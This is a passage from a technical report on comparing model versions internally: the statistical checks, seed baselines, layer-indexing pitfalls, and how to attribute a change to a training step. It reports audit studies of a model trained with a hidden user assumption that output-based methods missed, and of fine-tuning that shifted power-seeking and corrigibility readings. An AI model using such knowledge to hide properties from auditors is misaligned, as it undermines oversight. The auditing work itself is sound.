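Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the changes by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and LaTeX equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. Neither method looked inside the models, so this is not a test against crosscoders, but it does show how much an investigator can learn without access to the weights.

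In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent compares two models by writing its own prompts and testing its guesses on both. The agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helplines when refusing requests about violence, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

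Both teams also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. All the output-based methods missed this assumption and instead found side effects, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the responses they collected, so no analysis of those responses could have revealed it. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have helped, but they did not test this.

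The advantage of a crosscoder is less clear for the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found. Someone could have noticed the difference in copyright refusals without any dictionary, by asking GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model for song lyrics. The crosscoder does provide a direction at a known layer, which an investigator can amplify or suppress to test whether it controls the behaviour.

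## Telling a real difference from measurement error and training variation

Some of Jiralerspong and Bricken's features, such as those about Taiwan, appeared in only two or three of five crosscoder runs, although the two models were the same each time. Probes and similarity scores can also show differences that have nothing to do with how the new version was trained. An investigator can measure each source of apparent change with a comparison that varies only that source:

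| Source of apparent change | Comparison that measures it |
|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Same version and same probe, different test items |
| Fitting of the probe | Same version and same test items, probe refitted on other training items or with another seed |
| Layer numbering or preprocessing | Same version, processed once with each version's code and settings |
| Training run | Two runs of the same recipe that differ only in random seed |

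Test items, probe fitting and processing errors can make identical weights look different. Separate training runs produce weights that really are different, but retraining the old version might have produced just as large a difference. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact (one particular set of weights) from the procedure that produced it. Comparing two releases can show that the artifacts differ, but one run of each training recipe can't support a claim about what the new procedure does.

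### A gap of 0.007 on 1,000 test items

Suppose probe accuracy is 0.777 on the old version and 0.784 on the new one, which is the gap between the two Mitra versions at layer 9. With n independent test items, the standard error of an accuracy p is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.78 · 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

If each version had its own sample of 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times as large, about 0.0185. The 95% interval would run from −0.029 to 0.043, so the gap would be no evidence of a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest change that a study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In this example, that change is 0.052, over seven times the observed gap. Detecting a gap of 0.007 that often would take about 55,000 items per version.

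Testing both versions on the same items usually narrows the interval, because items that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Only items that exactly one version's probe gets right affect the result. If b items are right only on the new version and c only on the old one, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. All three rows below have the same gap of 7 items in 1,000:

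| Right on new version only | Right on old version only | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 168 | 0.0185 | −0.029 to 0.043 |
| 27 | 20 | 0.0069 | −0.006 to 0.020 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.002 to 0.012 |

The top row is roughly what to expect if the probes make their errors independently, in which case pairing gains nothing. In the middle row the interval still includes zero, but the investigator can report more than "no difference found". Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, here ±0.018. If a change of 2 points (0.02) is too small to matter, the investigator can call the versions equivalent on this measure.

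These formulas assume independent items. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions and found that the correlation between their answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. For a tabular model, the equivalent is to resample whole tables, because the queries in a table share context rows.

Testing on more items gives a more precise estimate of the gap between these two sets of weights, but it doesn't measure how much two runs of an unchanged recipe would differ. Measuring that requires training more than once. If the true probe accuracy of such runs has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.014 even with infinitely many test items, which is twice the observed gap.

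### Refitting the probe

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) gives the accuracy of probes for syntax, each trained with three random seeds. Three of the models appear in both a base and an instruction-tuned version:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.938, 0.938, 0.896 | 0.833, 0.812, 0.896 | −0.077 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.812, 0.833, 0.833 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 | −0.201 |
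| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.604, 0.479, 0.625 | 0.646, 0.604, 0.729 | +0.091 |

Retraining the probe on the Gemma base model changes its accuracy by up to 0.146, which is more than the difference between the versions. The Llama result is the same across seeds, but it still has sampling error from the test set. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test set has 48 items. An accuracy of 0.625 would then have a standard error of 0.07. If the two versions' errors are independent, the Llama difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and the other two differences are about one standard error each.

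A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so changing the seed alone has no effect if the fit converges. The investigator then has to vary the training items. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the standard deviation of probe AUC across three random train-test splits was below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Each split changes both the fitted probe and the test items, so these figures include variation from both.

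Fitting the probe can also fail. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checks that every fit has converged and rejects the whole set of results if any layer's fit has not. In one test, an overly strong penalty lowered a layer's probe accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418. A penalty that suits one version could be too strong for another, so the penalty is worth checking on both.

### Layers that are off by one

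Jiang compares transformers with Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. The Hugging Face library records a hidden state before each block in GPT-NeoX models such as Pythia, but after each block in Mamba. If a property becomes decodable after 10 blocks in both, it appears at entry 10 of Pythia's list and entry 9 of Mamba's (counting from 0). An investigator who compares the lists entry by entry would wrongly conclude that the property becomes decodable one layer earlier in Mamba.

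A Mamba block also returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, so someone who saves only the stream misses that block's output. In Jiang's measurements, the resulting error was 31% of the true vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

This kind of mistake had affected one of Jiang's own conclusions. Removing the probe's direction from a fine-tuned Mamba model with 130 million parameters had seemed to do little harm at any layer, because the probe and the intervention used different vectors. When both used the same vector, removing the direction at layer 19 (layers are numbered 0 to 23) eliminated 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy on a bracket-counting task.

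Three checks catch most of these errors:

- Train a probe on the first recorded entry for a property that depends on earlier tokens. If the entry is the input embedding, the probe should be at chance. Jiang's scored 0.496 where chance was 0.5.
- Multiply the last entry by the readout matrix. If this gives the model's logits, the library has already normalised that entry.
- Look at the CKA matrix between the versions. If every layer's best match is exactly one layer away, an indexing error is a likelier explanation than a reorganised network.

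The safest approach is to copy the residual stream directly after each block instead of using the library's list, and to use the same code for both versions, as Jiang did.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two measures of the same representations can differ in how much they vary with the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the training data. They froze each copy and trained five small classifiers on its representations to identify which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied between copies, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias for each occupation and US employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that spread came from training the classifiers, but a large part came from the pretraining seed.

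The researchers then tried to reduce the bias using text with swapped gendered pronouns. Their two experiments correspond to the two main kinds of version pair in this report.

Further training each of the 25 copies on the altered text produced descendants whose average correlation was 0.26, down from 0.42. The ranges before and after overlapped, but comparing each copy with its own descendant gave a p-value of 0.001. Another 25 models, retrained from scratch on the altered text, averaged 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the descendants, but these models could not be paired and the p-value was 0.132.

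These p-values come from a method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which randomly draws seeds and test items with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the second experiment, resampling only the seeds lowered the p-value to 0.005, and resampling only the test items lowered it to 0.053. Leaving out either source of variation would therefore have overstated the evidence.

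PolyPythias is a similar collection of newer language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) probed the models for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the representations remained similar across seeds. But the probes used a learned weighted average of all the layers, so this result doesn't show that the information was at the same layer in every run. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately across seeds (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

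Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden spikes in the training loss and unusual final accuracy. If a developer ran a recipe only once and got a run like these, a comparison with the next release could show a large change that retraining with the old recipe would also have produced.

Jiang's results show how much the layer can vary. Four small transformers, differing only in their random seed, learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones so far. Probe accuracy after the fourth and last layer was close to 100% for every seed, but after the third it ranged from 63% to 98%. An investigator comparing two of these runs could easily conclude that the computation had moved by a layer, although only the seed had changed. On the same task, third-layer accuracy varied much less in Mamba models. Of two older recurrent designs, the LSTM also varied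 much less, while the GRU varied even more than the transformers. These are tiny models trained for one purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to foundation models.

The evidence from language models is more reassuring, but it comes from a coarser measure. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computes CKA between all pairs of layers within each model and compares the matrices across three seeds. After 10 billion training tokens, the average difference was between 0.014 and 0.020, and the patterns correlated at 0.99. These results don't contradict Jiang's, because CKA summarises all the activations, and a single property can change without affecting CKA much.

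Similarity scores between versions need a baseline of scores between runs of the same training recipe. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trains ten models for each of three training objectives, which gives 45 pairs per objective. Each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The study calculates its confidence intervals by leaving out one model at a time. A new recipe has a detectable effect if old and new models are reliably less alike than two old models.

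Few people can repeat the pretraining of a large model, but repeating a fine-tuning run costs far less. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of their medical-advice model, and Zhou did the same in an experiment with invented cues, which the next section covers.

### Versions at different stages of learning

Two versions can also differ because one has learned its task better. Jiang probed models with 1.4 billion parameters for the type of bracket that would have to close next. One Pythia run was near chance and one Mamba run scored 0.808, but the runs also differed in how accurately they performed their task. When Jiang probed each model at the first checkpoint where it reached a fixed accuracy, and again at the end of training, all four scores were between 0.844 and 0.871, and the apparent effect of architecture disappeared.

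When a release includes intermediate checkpoints, it makes sense to compare the versions at equal accuracy as well as at the end of training. However, if the new version is more accurate because it computes the answer differently, choosing an earlier checkpoint to match the old version's accuracy may remove the change the investigator wants to find. With only the final weights, investigators usually can't make the equal-accuracy comparison, so they can't rule out that a difference in training progress explains the change.

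### Comparing a version with itself

Kaplan's study measures whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to seek extra resources. In the null test, the same model answers every question twice, and the study compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 tests, the number expected by chance.

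Simply repeating this test on activations would be uninformative. A chat model picks its words partly at random, but the same weights give the same activations for the same prompt, apart from rounding. The investigator has to reintroduce the variation:

- **Prompts and probes.** Split the prompts into two random halves, train and test a probe on each, and compare the curves. Each half has fewer items, so these gaps will be somewhat larger than the noise in the full comparison.
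- **Processing.** Run the old version with the new version's code, precision and prompt format. If its activations change by more than rounding error, the set-up alone can produce a difference between versions. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model's behaviour varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a reason to run both versions on the same machine.
- **Training.** Compare two runs that differ only in seed.

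Kaplan's internal measurements show why the training comparison matters. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers, then measured how far its layer 16 activations shifted along directions associated with various traits. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift produced by entirely harmful advice.

| Trait | Shift when 25% of the advice is harmful | Difference between two seeds |
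|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 20% | 16% |
| Honesty | 19% | 12% |
| Harmlessness | 54% | 2% |
| Corrigibility | 18% | 21% |
| Confidence | 13% | 22% |

Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts would make all five shifts look real. But for corrigibility and confidence, two runs on the same data with different seeds differ by more than the supposed effect. The estimates of these seed differences are rough because they come from three pairs of runs. The steady rise in these readings at higher shares of harmful advice is better evidence than the value at 25% alone.

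An untrained network provides another null test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. If two releases have different architectures, running the comparison on untrained copies of both shows how much of the difference exists before training.

### Searching many layers and measures

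Testing 24 layers at the 5% level gives a 71% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, and testing three measures per layer raises it to 98%. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real risk is lower, but still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0021 for 24 layers. Jiang uses Holm's procedure, a somewhat less strict version. A permutation test needs enough repetitions to make a p-value below the threshold possible. With 500 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.0020, which is just low enough for 24 tests but too high for 72.

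Bonferroni's correction is too strict when layers are similar. Repeating the whole search on shuffled data, as Gröger and colleagues do, avoids this. Their shuffle tests only whether two models are related at all, but a different one can test whether two related versions differ:

1. Record whether each item is right or wrong at every layer of both versions, and find the largest gap in accuracy at any layer.
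2. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, swap the old and new results at all layers together.
3. Find the largest gap again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the original one, after adding 1 to both counts.

Swapping all the layers together preserves the similarity between layers. Like the paired interval, this test accounts only for variation from the choice of test items, not from probe fitting or training seeds.

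Choosing a layer for a later experiment also needs a rule. In one of Jiang's tasks, several layers tied at 100% probe accuracy, and the layer picked as best in a four-layer Mamba model was the third for two seeds and the fourth for the other two. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth, so averaging the four results made a difference in layer choice look like a difference between models. Jiang now takes the earliest layer within 0.5 points of the best. That margin suits accuracies near 100%, but it should be wider in the example with 1,000 items and an accuracy of 0.78, where 0.5 points is less than half a standard error.

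A plan written in advance should state the property, prompts, layer or layer rule, measure, statistical test, and smallest change that would matter, so that the data can't influence these choices. An investigator who needs data to choose the layer can use half the items for that and the other half for the test. Kaplan picked self-interest for further study because it had shown a drop of about 18 points in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a result because it is large.

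Jiang wrote down pass-or-fail rules for six follow-up tests before training the models. For one rule, Jiang predicted how three new tasks would behave, but none of the predictions held for both architectures, so Jiang dropped the claim. Another rule relied on the layer at which a property first appears, but within each architecture that layer was the same in every condition, so the planned correlation was undefined. Trying the measure on the old version first would help catch this kind of problem.

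### An order for the checks

It is best to start with cheap checks that could invalidate everything after them:

1. Write down the comparison before looking at any results from the new version.
2. Check the layer numbering and preprocessing, including the last layer's normalisation.
3. Compare the old version with itself, using split prompts and the new version's code and settings.
4. Test both versions on the same items and calculate a paired interval, resampling whole questions or tables where items are related.
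5. Refit the probes on other training items, and with other seeds if their training is random.
6. Correct for the number of layers and measures searched.
7. If checkpoints are available, compare the versions at equal accuracy.
8. Compare the difference with the spread between training runs of the same recipe. Someone who can't retrain the models can still conclude from the earlier steps that the two sets of weights differ, but not that a new recipe made them differ.

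## Attributing a difference to a specific training change

Suppose a difference between two releases survives all these checks. The developer has often announced something new about the training too, and people naturally connect the two. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. The two versions differ internally.
2. The developer made a particular change to the training.
3. Nothing else relevant changed.
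4. Without that change, the difference would not have appeared.
5. So the change caused the difference.

People usually give evidence for the first two statements and assume the next two. For example, when Biloš and colleagues disabled Mitra's first block, v1.1 lost far more accuracy than v1 (41.1 points against 15.8). They suggest in passing that different training procedures caused the gap, but don't claim to have tested this.

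The knockouts are good evidence that these two sets of weights differ. Attributing the difference to the training procedure is vague, because both versions have the same architecture and everything else that could make their weights differ, apart from the random seed, is part of that procedure. The explanation therefore amounts to little more than a claim that the gap isn't due to chance, and nobody has tested even that. A second run of v1's recipe with another seed might also depend heavily on its first block.

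Attributing the difference to the training mixture, as Biloš and colleagues do elsewhere, is more informative. But it also requires that the optimizer, the length of training and everything else that matters stayed the same, and public accounts of v1.1 don't include this information.

### The version that nobody trained

The claim about what would have happened without the change is a counterfactual. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, treat a closely related problem formally. They ask how a model would behave if one stage of its training had not happened, and define the effect of that stage as

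τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the outcome with the stage and Y(0) the outcome without it. Any one model has only one training history, so an investigator can observe only one of the two values and has to estimate the other.

For Mitra v1.1, the outcome could be the accuracy lost without the first block, which makes Y(1) 41.1 points. v1's loss of 15.8 points can serve as Y(0) only if the developers changed nothing except the mixture. Even then, each value comes from a single run, so the comparison should use averages over several seeds.

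The most direct way to estimate Y(0) is to train the model without the change. This is feasible for at least some tabular models, since Biloš and colleagues trained TabICL v1 from scratch with and without its encoding of column positions. Nobody has reported a similar experiment for Mitra's training mixture.

### Changes that matter only together

Developers often change several things at once. The account of the second-generation Mitra classifier, for example, lists about five changes, including a new prior, a better optimizer and longer contexts.

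Suppose a new release combines only two changes, new data and longer training. The table gives invented figures for how many points of accuracy the model loses without its first block, under two assumptions about how the changes work.

| Recipe | If the changes work only together | If either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 16 | 16 |
| Old recipe with new data | 16 | 41 |
| Old recipe with longer training | 16 | 41 |
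| New recipe (both changes) | 41 | 41 |

If the changes work only together, adding either one to the old recipe does nothing, while removing either one from the new recipe eliminates the whole 25-point increase. A developer who only tests adding them would conclude that neither matters, while one who only tests removing them would credit each with all 25 points. Both sets of measurements are correct, but the increase can't be divided into a part due to the data and a part due to the longer training. The interaction is 41 − 16 − 16 + 16 = 25, the same calculation that Zhou uses for early and late layers.

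If either of two training changes is enough to produce the full difference, removing one from the new recipe has no effect, because the other still produces it. The statement "without that change, the difference would not have appeared" is then false for both changes. Knocking out one layer at a time misses backup layers for the same reason.

Separating two changes takes four training runs, one for each row of the table. The number doubles with each further change, so five changes that can each be on or off need 2⁵ = 32 runs, or 96 with three seeds per recipe. There are cheaper designs, but they rely on assumptions:

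- Adding one change at a time to the old recipe takes 6 runs, including the old recipe itself. It misses changes that work only together.
- Removing one change at a time from the new recipe also takes 6 runs. It misses changes that can replace each other.
- A well-chosen half of the 32 recipes is enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten interactions between pairs, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

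Training all 32 recipes gives a more precise estimate of each change's effect than comparing two runs. Suppose runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing one run that includes a change with one that doesn't gives an effect with a standard error of about 7 points. In the full design, 16 runs include the change and 16 don't, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points even with only one seed per recipe. However, this estimate is an average across recipes. If two changes have a 25-point effect together but none separately, the average effect of each is 12.5 points, although its effect in any actual recipe is either 0 or 25.

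Testing only one change takes far fewer runs. Training the new recipe with and without that change, using three seeds each, takes six. This tests whether the new recipe needs the change to produce the difference, which is often all that researchers claim.

### Checkpoints after each training stage

Few people can retrain a large language model even six times, but some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. OLMo 2 has checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Laubrock used these checkpoints to find out when models became worse at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 and Apertus had declined by the end of SFT and changed little in the later stages. In the conversational version of OLMo 3, however, d′ on the chat messages was −0.09 after SFT and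 fell to −0.30 only after preference training.

This is strong evidence about timing, because preference training can't have caused a drop that was already there before it began. But each training stage combines data, a training objective, a learning rate and a number of steps, so the checkpoints don't show which part of SFT was responsible.

The stages are also cumulative, and their order is fixed. Suppose one stage introduces the new data from the table above and the next adds the longer training. If the changes work only together, the loss stays at 16 points with the new data and rises to 41 when the longer training is added, so the longer training appears to cause the whole increase. Reversing the order would make the new data appear responsible. If either change is enough on its own, whichever comes first appears to cause the whole increase.

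In Zhou's measurements of the Tulu 3 checkpoints, the late layers' dependence on altered earlier layers grew most with preference training, but no checkpoint shows what preference training would have done to the base model without SFT.

OLMo 3 has three lines of post-training that start from the same base model. One is for explicit reasoning, one is for conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. Comparing these branches comes closer to testing a stage with and without its predecessor, though they probably differ in other ways too, such as their data.

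Zhang and colleagues propose estimating the effect of a training stage without retraining. For each step in the stage, they take the change it made to the weights and the optimizer's momentum. They calculate how later steps would have amplified or shrunk that change, and multiply the result by the gradient of the model's performance with respect to its final weights. They add up these products over all the steps to estimate the effect of the stage. In experiments on image classification and the detection of toxic text, the method identified stages in which models had learned misleading correlations.

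The estimate relies on a linear approximation, which is probably less accurate for a long stage that changes the weights a lot. The estimate for two stages together always equals the sum of their individual estimates, so it can't reveal an interaction between them. It also requires a detailed record of the training run. The published derivation covers stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam.

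### Small runs and tracing components to their data

Developers can also test a change on a small model and assume that it has the same effect on a large one. In terms of the table, model size is another factor, and developers are assuming that it doesn't interact with the change. This assumption may hold for some properties but not others, so developers need evidence for it for each property they measure.

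According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, ordinary training data attribution credits behaviour entirely to the training data and ignores the model's internal computation. In a related approach, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) try to connect the data to the computation by tracing a single component to the training examples that shaped it. They mainly study induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely.

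They measure how strongly a head does this with a score f, and estimate the influence of a training example z as

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example, ∇f is the gradient of the head's score, and H describes the curvature of the loss. All three are computed over only the head's weights. A positive value means giving the example slightly more weight in training should strengthen the head.

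Since this is only an estimate, Chen and colleagues checked it by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period in which the heads form. They kept the same data order and seeds, and either ignored or duplicated the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total. Ignoring these examples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples had little effect. Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

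However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed or duplicated the examples. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in part of this period. The data mainly affected when the heads formed. Someone comparing two such runs at an early checkpoint could find an induction head in only one of them and correctly attribute the difference to the data, but the difference would disappear with more training.

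The experiments also give some support to small-scale tests. Chen and colleagues used the influential examples from the 14-million-parameter model to generate synthetic training data, which raised the induction scores of all four model sizes by 10% to 16%. In the largest model, this data raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for data derived from that model itself. One effect therefore carried over across an elevenfold range of sizes, though all four models are far smaller than current releases. The researchers also computed influences for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them because of the cost, so they did not check those results causally.

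The method can also miss indirect causes. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records which token came before, so training examples can strengthen the induction head by improving the earlier one. Chen and colleagues leave such effects out because they found no clean way to separate them.

### Zhou's experiment with familiar and invented cues

Late layers depend on the altered early layers more in some descendants than in others. Comparing released models can't show why, because they differ in too many ways, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed in a single respect.

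Each training problem had a short answer that the model had to give in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or spelled backwards. In one condition, an ordinary instruction specified the format. In the other, an invented code such as "::DAX::" replaced the instruction, and the model had to learn what each code meant. Both conditions used the same problems, required responses, optimizer, LoRA settings and number of updates. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under both conditions, with three seeds and 1,928 examples per run, then measured the interaction on 117 new problems in all four formats.

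Every model learned the task, using the right format at least 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning also changed the weights by similar amounts in both conditions. The interactions, in logits, were nevertheless quite different:

| Base model | Seed | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
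| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average difference is +5.56 logits for Qwen (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and +4.18 for Llama (2.11 to 6.70). These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they run almost exactly from the lowest seed result to the highest, as tends to happen when resampling only three values. The direction of the difference is better supported than its size. All six runs shifted in the same direction, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the invented codes made no difference.

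Learning a new code increased the dependence on altered early layers, but the interaction was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with the invented codes.

Zhou also changed the measurement during the study. It compares the logit of the correct first token with that of an alternative. Zhou originally chose the alternative separately for each condition, but the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to one shared alternative before pooling the results. Only one of the six runs predated the switch, and Zhou rescored it. Using the correct token's logit alone leaves the Llama result almost unchanged at +4.13 but reduces the Qwen result to +2.15, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.06 to 5.05).

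Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already recognise a familiar instruction, so the late layers can use their output, but that the early layers must first learn what a new code means. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't identify the components involved.

The firmest conclusion for released models is that equal outputs are poor evidence of equal computation, because two descendants can give the same responses and still distribute computation differently across their layers. The experiment also shows that the cues a model learns to respond to are one possible cause of the spread among the Llama descendants. It doesn't show that they explain why the final Tulu model scores 2.20 and OpenMath2 scores −0.54, because none of the developers ran a version of the training recipe that would isolate the cues.

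### Laubrock's experiment with authorship judgments

Laubrock asked why post-training made models worse at judging authorship but better at judging negated statements. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning data contain examples of only the second task. Among the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. These counts fit the explanation, but many other features of the data could have caused the same changes in performance.

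To test whether such examples can have this effect, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations sampled from the original data. One condition used only these conversations. The other four each added 1,994 judgments of German news texts, with one of the following:

- correct labels for human and AI authorship
- stereotyped labels, which marked the more formal texts as written by AI regardless of who wrote them
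- random labels
- an unrelated question about the topic of the same texts

Each condition had three seeds. The table gives the average d′ of the models' answers (0 is chance).

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated question | Official SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
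| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The random labels are the most useful baseline because models trained on them also learned to answer with the two permitted words. Compared with random labels, correct labels raised d′ by 2.23 on the newspaper segments (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 3.17) and by 1.36 on the textbook summaries (1.11 to 1.64), but lowered it by 0.36 on the chat messages (0.06 to 0.69). The intervals cover variation between texts but not between seeds.

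The chat judgments may have worsened because features that mark AI authorship in news tend to mark human authorship in the chats. Laubrock trained a probe to recognise AI-written news in the base model and applied it to the chats, where its d′ was −0.44. If the correct labels had taught the model to use the same features, its answers on individual chats should correlate with the probe's scores. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels. It remained 0.59 or higher after controlling for the predictions of simple classifiers based on words or letter sequences.

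Laubrock also looked for internal changes and found that probes on the text itself worked almost as well after fine-tuning. Probes at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, transferred less well between the base and fine-tuned models. On the newspaper segments, in the upper third of the layers, transferring a probe lowered its d′ by 2.09 after training on correct labels and by 0.86 after training on random labels, even though the latter barely changed the answers on those texts. A training change can therefore cause a clear internal difference that has little to do with any difference in behaviour.

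The experiment supports all four statements of the attribution argument for the fine-tuned models themselves. The conditions shared the same background conversations and training settings, and the random-label condition shows what the models would have done without valid labels. About 2,000 examples were enough to determine whether the answers ranked texts correctly or in reverse.

For the official release, OLMo 2's developers updated all its weights on the full dataset, and its d′ fell to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock's conversations-only condition used LoRA and about 2% of the data, and the model's judgments stayed close to those of the base model. Because this smaller run didn't reproduce the drop, it can't show which part of the official data was responsible. Laubrock suggests repeating the experiment with more of the original data, or removing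 particular parts of it, such as conversations in which the assistant talks about AI.

### Making the change itself the thing to explain

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that in such cases an explanation should take as input the earlier version, the later version and the intervention that produced one from the other. It should explain a measured change in behaviour that exceeds a threshold chosen for the application. Most methods instead explain why one model gives an answer, and some explain two versions separately and compare the results.

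They list ten requirements in four groups. Measurements should be comparable between versions, and findings should be robust and specific to the intervention. The explanation should also make claims that other interventions can test, and it should record when the change first appeared and which data and settings support each claim. Specificity is the requirement most relevant to attribution. To meet it, they propose a placebo, a model trained in the same way except for the feature suspected of causing the difference.

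In the medical example, the placebo is the control model fine-tuned on correct advice. The 95% confidence interval for the change in its rate of urgent-care recommendations runs from −4.3 to +18.3 percentage points. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for the model trained on harmful advice, so medical fine-tuning in general can't explain that model's drop. Copying the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer raised the rate in the harmful-advice model but did not raise it significantly in the placebo.

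One of three objections Ciaperoni and colleagues discuss is that testing behaviour is enough. They reply that tests can't anticipate future changes or support targeted repairs. The medical example gives some support to the claim about repairs, because steering the model at the divergent layer made its advice safer. But the explanation came after the change, so the example doesn't show that internal explanations predict new changes better than tests do.

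Comparing two versions of a model can reveal losses that existing methods for explaining a single model would miss, which convincingly answers another objection, that those methods suffice. In one experiment, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on both the original and fine-tuned versions and looked at the 20 features whose activation had changed most. Eight had become weaker, and none of these was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only that model's most active features would not have noticed what it had lost.

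The last objection is that researchers already compare versions, so the proposal only adds formal language. Ciaperoni and colleagues answer that current studies meet only some of the requirements. For example, CKA can locate a difference without showing that it matters, and a feature dictionary can find one without linking it to the intervention. Their answer seems right, although the individual checks are familiar, and the proposal is more useful as a reporting standard than as a new method.

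The proposal doesn't solve the problem of bundled changes, because its definition treats everything that happened between two versions as a single intervention. The medical placebo works because the researchers ran the training themselves and could change the quality of the advice while keeping everything else the same. For a commercial release, the developer would have to supply a placebo, and outsiders may not know what it should leave out.

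### What developers disclose

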